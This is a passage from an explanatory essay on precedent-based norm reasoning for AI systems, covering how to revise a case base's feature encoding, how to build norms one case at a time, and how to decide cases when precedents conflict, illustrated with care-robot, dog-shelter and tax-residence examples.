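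Combining the four features into two would have made the case base fully consistent without relabeling any cases. One feature would be whether the hospital is at the required distance for this type of patient, and the other would be the number of years past the pension age. Meeting the distance requirement always favors the claim, and so does being more years past the pension age, so the original rule would never treat a stronger claim worse than a weaker one. But the designer has to understand how the features interact before combining them.

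### A procedure for revising an encoding

Both the welfare data and the COMPAS scores had to be diagnosed before anyone could suggest a repair. For a case base that people have decided, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. **Find the contradictions.** Compare every pair of cases with opposite verdicts, and start with the case that contradicts the most others.
2. **Check the verdicts.** Read the full record of both cases, and ask whether the panel still stands by both decisions. If one is mistaken or out of date, mark it so that it no longer binds.
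3. **Check the ascription.** Have someone who doesn't know the verdicts encode both cases again, and correct any errors.
4. **Revise the vocabulary.** If the verdicts and the ascription are both sound, look for something the panel relied on that the code omits. Then split a factor that covers two different things, add a factor or dimension, or move the boundary of a bin. If a feature has no fixed direction, relax its ordering so that its values no longer count as better or worse than one another.
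5. **Update the older cases.** Go back to their records and find the value of any new feature.
6. **Measure again.** Compute consistency and coverage, and include some cases that played no part in the revision.

The vocabulary comes last because changing it affects every case, while correcting a verdict or an ascription affects only one.

Suppose the panel stands by both verdicts behind the contradiction between Walter's and Inez's moderate falls, and both severity scores are right, but Inez's file says that she hit her head. The designer could move the bin's boundary to between 4 and 5, or add "hit their head" as a factor for reporting. Either change restores full consistency, but they give different results for a fall of severity 5 with no blow to the head. Inez's case forces the robot to report that fall under the new boundary, while Walter's case forces privacy if the new factor is added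 instead. The two measures can't show which repair is right, so the designer has to find out why the panel ruled as it did.

Suppose the panel says that the blow to the head was decisive. The encoding now has six codes, since each of the three ranges can occur with or without a blow. Walter and Otto didn't hit their heads, but nobody recorded whether Rosa did. If the encoder marks this as unknown, her case would require the robot to keep every minor fall private under van Woerkom's version of the result model, even a fall with a blow to the head. Somebody should therefore ask Rosa. If she landed only on her hip, the encoder can mark the factor as false. Her case then no longer covers minor falls with a blow to the head, which leaves one of the six codes unsettled.

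A solver can find such gaps for the panel to decide, as Z3 did with the welfare benefit. Here it would find the case of a minor fall with a blow to the head. If the panel rules that the robot must report it, all six codes are settled. If a new verdict contradicts an old one, the search stops and the designer returns to the start of the revision procedure.

The solver may return gaps in any order, so the panel may make more rulings than it needs to. For example, if the panel has decided only Rosa's and Otto's falls on the original scale, severities 3 to 7 are still open. Ruling on them in order from 3 may take five rulings, but always ruling on the middle of the open range takes at most three. A designer should also skip combinations that will never occur.

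Revision can also remove detail. If merging two factors creates no contradictions and the panel sees no difference between them, the shorter list settles more cases. Research on maintaining case bases in other fields includes similar methods. Schack's *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion* describes strategies for keeping a case base compact, such as deleting parts of cases instead of whole cases and adding new cases in unexplored regions.

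Testing against decided cases assumes that most of the verdicts are worth preserving. If a norm has a measurable purpose, its results can provide a further check. In the seminar report by Ciabattoni and colleagues, Mehdi Dastani describes a method that revises norms using records of how agents behaved. The revised norms were much better than the originals at separating behavior that served the system's objectives from behavior that didn't.

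### Building norms one decision at a time

The vocabulary doesn't have to be complete before the system starts. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) argues that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, with each court responding to the case in front of it. Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that AI systems such as their robot childminder could acquire norms in the same way.

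Thölke explains that with precedents, people only have to decide individual cases, and the program works out what those decisions require in other cases. Writing norms by hand produces rules that people can inspect, but it is impractical for large bodies of norms. Machine learning can handle large amounts of data, but it is hard to see what the system has learned. A precedent-based system could collect cases by observing people or by extracting facts from documents. A project led by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Mateis has a similar goal. Its funder, WWTF, says it aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions and to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use.

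Thölke illustrates the process with a shelter that decides who may adopt a dog. It accepted Ursula because she had owned a pet, although her apartment was small. It rejected Victor because he worked shifts, although he had owned a pet and earned enough. The next applicant, William, has owned a pet, works shifts and has a small apartment. Under the reason model, the shelter must reject him, because Victor's case ranks shift work above having owned a pet.

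Tara's application has the same three factors as William's, but her spouse lives with her. No earlier case mentioned a spouse, so the shelter may accept her on the ground that she has owned a pet and has a spouse at home. Accepting her would create an exception that nobody had to foresee. Shift work would still outweigh experience with pets alone, but not experience with pets combined with a spouse at home.

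The same freedom raises a serious objection. If designers can add features whenever they like, no set of verdicts will ever count as inconsistent, because any two real cases differ in some way, and there is always a feature that would excuse a departure from precedent or reconcile two contradictory decisions. For example, if the shelter had wanted to accept William, it could have added "owns a bicycle" as a factor in his favor.

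Measuring coverage answers only part of this objection. It exposes a feature like the person's identity, which separates every case from every other. But a feature that is true of William and hardly anyone else barely reduces coverage, because the old precedents still bind nearly all later applicants. An encoding can therefore score very well on both measures while containing several features that only excuse particular decisions.

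A better check is to ask what the feature would do in other cases. If the shelter would not have accepted Victor even with a bicycle, the bicycle is no reason to accept William. A spouse at home is a more plausible reason, because the spouse can look after the dog during Tara's shifts, and a spouse could do the same for Victor. The designer should put such questions to people who don't know which contradiction the feature is meant to remove. It also helps to record the reason for each new feature and check whether later panels rely on it.

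### When precedents disagree

Sometimes the decided cases really do contradict each other. For example, a robot childminder may learn from several families who disagree about bedtime, and encoding more detail about the children won't remove the contradiction. The original reason model can't handle this because it assumes a consistent case base.

Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, studies a weaker requirement, suggested by Horty, that a new decision must not introduce new inconsistencies. An inconsistency is a pair of opposing reasons that the precedents rank both ways. She proves that a court can always meet this requirement, however inconsistent the case base is, and is never required to decide for both sides.

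Her conditions lead to a simple test. A precedent *applies* to a new case if there are no relevant differences between them, in Prakken's sense. The court must decide for a side if a precedent for that side applies and none for the other side does. If precedents for both sides apply, or if no precedent applies, the court may decide either way.

In one of Canavotto's examples, two courts disagree about people who moved abroad and want to change their tax residence:

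| | Mr. A | Mrs. B | Mr. C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent only one month abroad (against a change) | yes | yes | yes |
| Owned a house at home (against a change) | | | yes |
| Had a permanent job abroad (for a change) | yes | yes | yes |
| Opened a bank account abroad (for a change) | | yes | |
| **Reason for the verdict** | one month | job | |
| **Verdict** | no change | change | ? |

The first court ranked the short stay above the job, and the second court did the reverse. But Mrs. B's case doesn't apply to Mr. C, because his house at home is a relevant difference. Mr. A's case does apply, because Mr. C also spent only one month abroad and has nothing in his favor that Mr. A lacked. The court must therefore rule against a change, even though the precedents conflict.

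The test also takes little computation. Checking directly for new inconsistencies would mean going through every pair of opposing reasons, about 67 million for CATO's 26 factors. Canavotto proves that comparing the proposed decision with each precedent is enough. If each side had won half of CATO's 148 cases, this would take at most 222 comparisons of reasons.

When a model tolerates a contradiction, the precedents no longer give any guidance where they conflict. With the three bins and no factor for head injuries, Walter's and Inez's cases both apply to every moderate fall, so the robot may either report it or keep it private. The single mistyped case among the 101 falls would do more harm because it would apply to every fall, and the robot would no longer be bound to keep any of them private. A designer who uses the tolerant model should therefore count a case as covered only if the precedents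 force exactly one outcome. Contradictions then lower coverage, so the designer still has a reason to look for errors.

When precedents for both sides apply, Canavotto suggests comparing the possible decisions by how many precedents support each one and how many conflict with it. A decision is better if fewer precedents conflict with it and at least as many support it. This is reasonable if the precedents are independent judgments of similar quality. For the childminder, though, it would let a family with 50 recorded decisions outvote one with five, even in the second family's own home. A separate case base for each family would be better, with other families' decisions used only where a family's own cases don't settle a question.

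Another approach is to estimate how much each reason weighs. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports an accuracy of at least 95% under reasonable circumstances, and at least 80% when the training cases were only a small share of all possible cases. Noise in the training data made little difference, and the method could handle inconsistent data. With numerical weights, a system can suggest an answer even where no precedent applies or where several conflict. But an auditor can't confirm that answer by pointing to a single earlier case, as with Mr. A's and Mr. C's, and has to trust the estimated weights.
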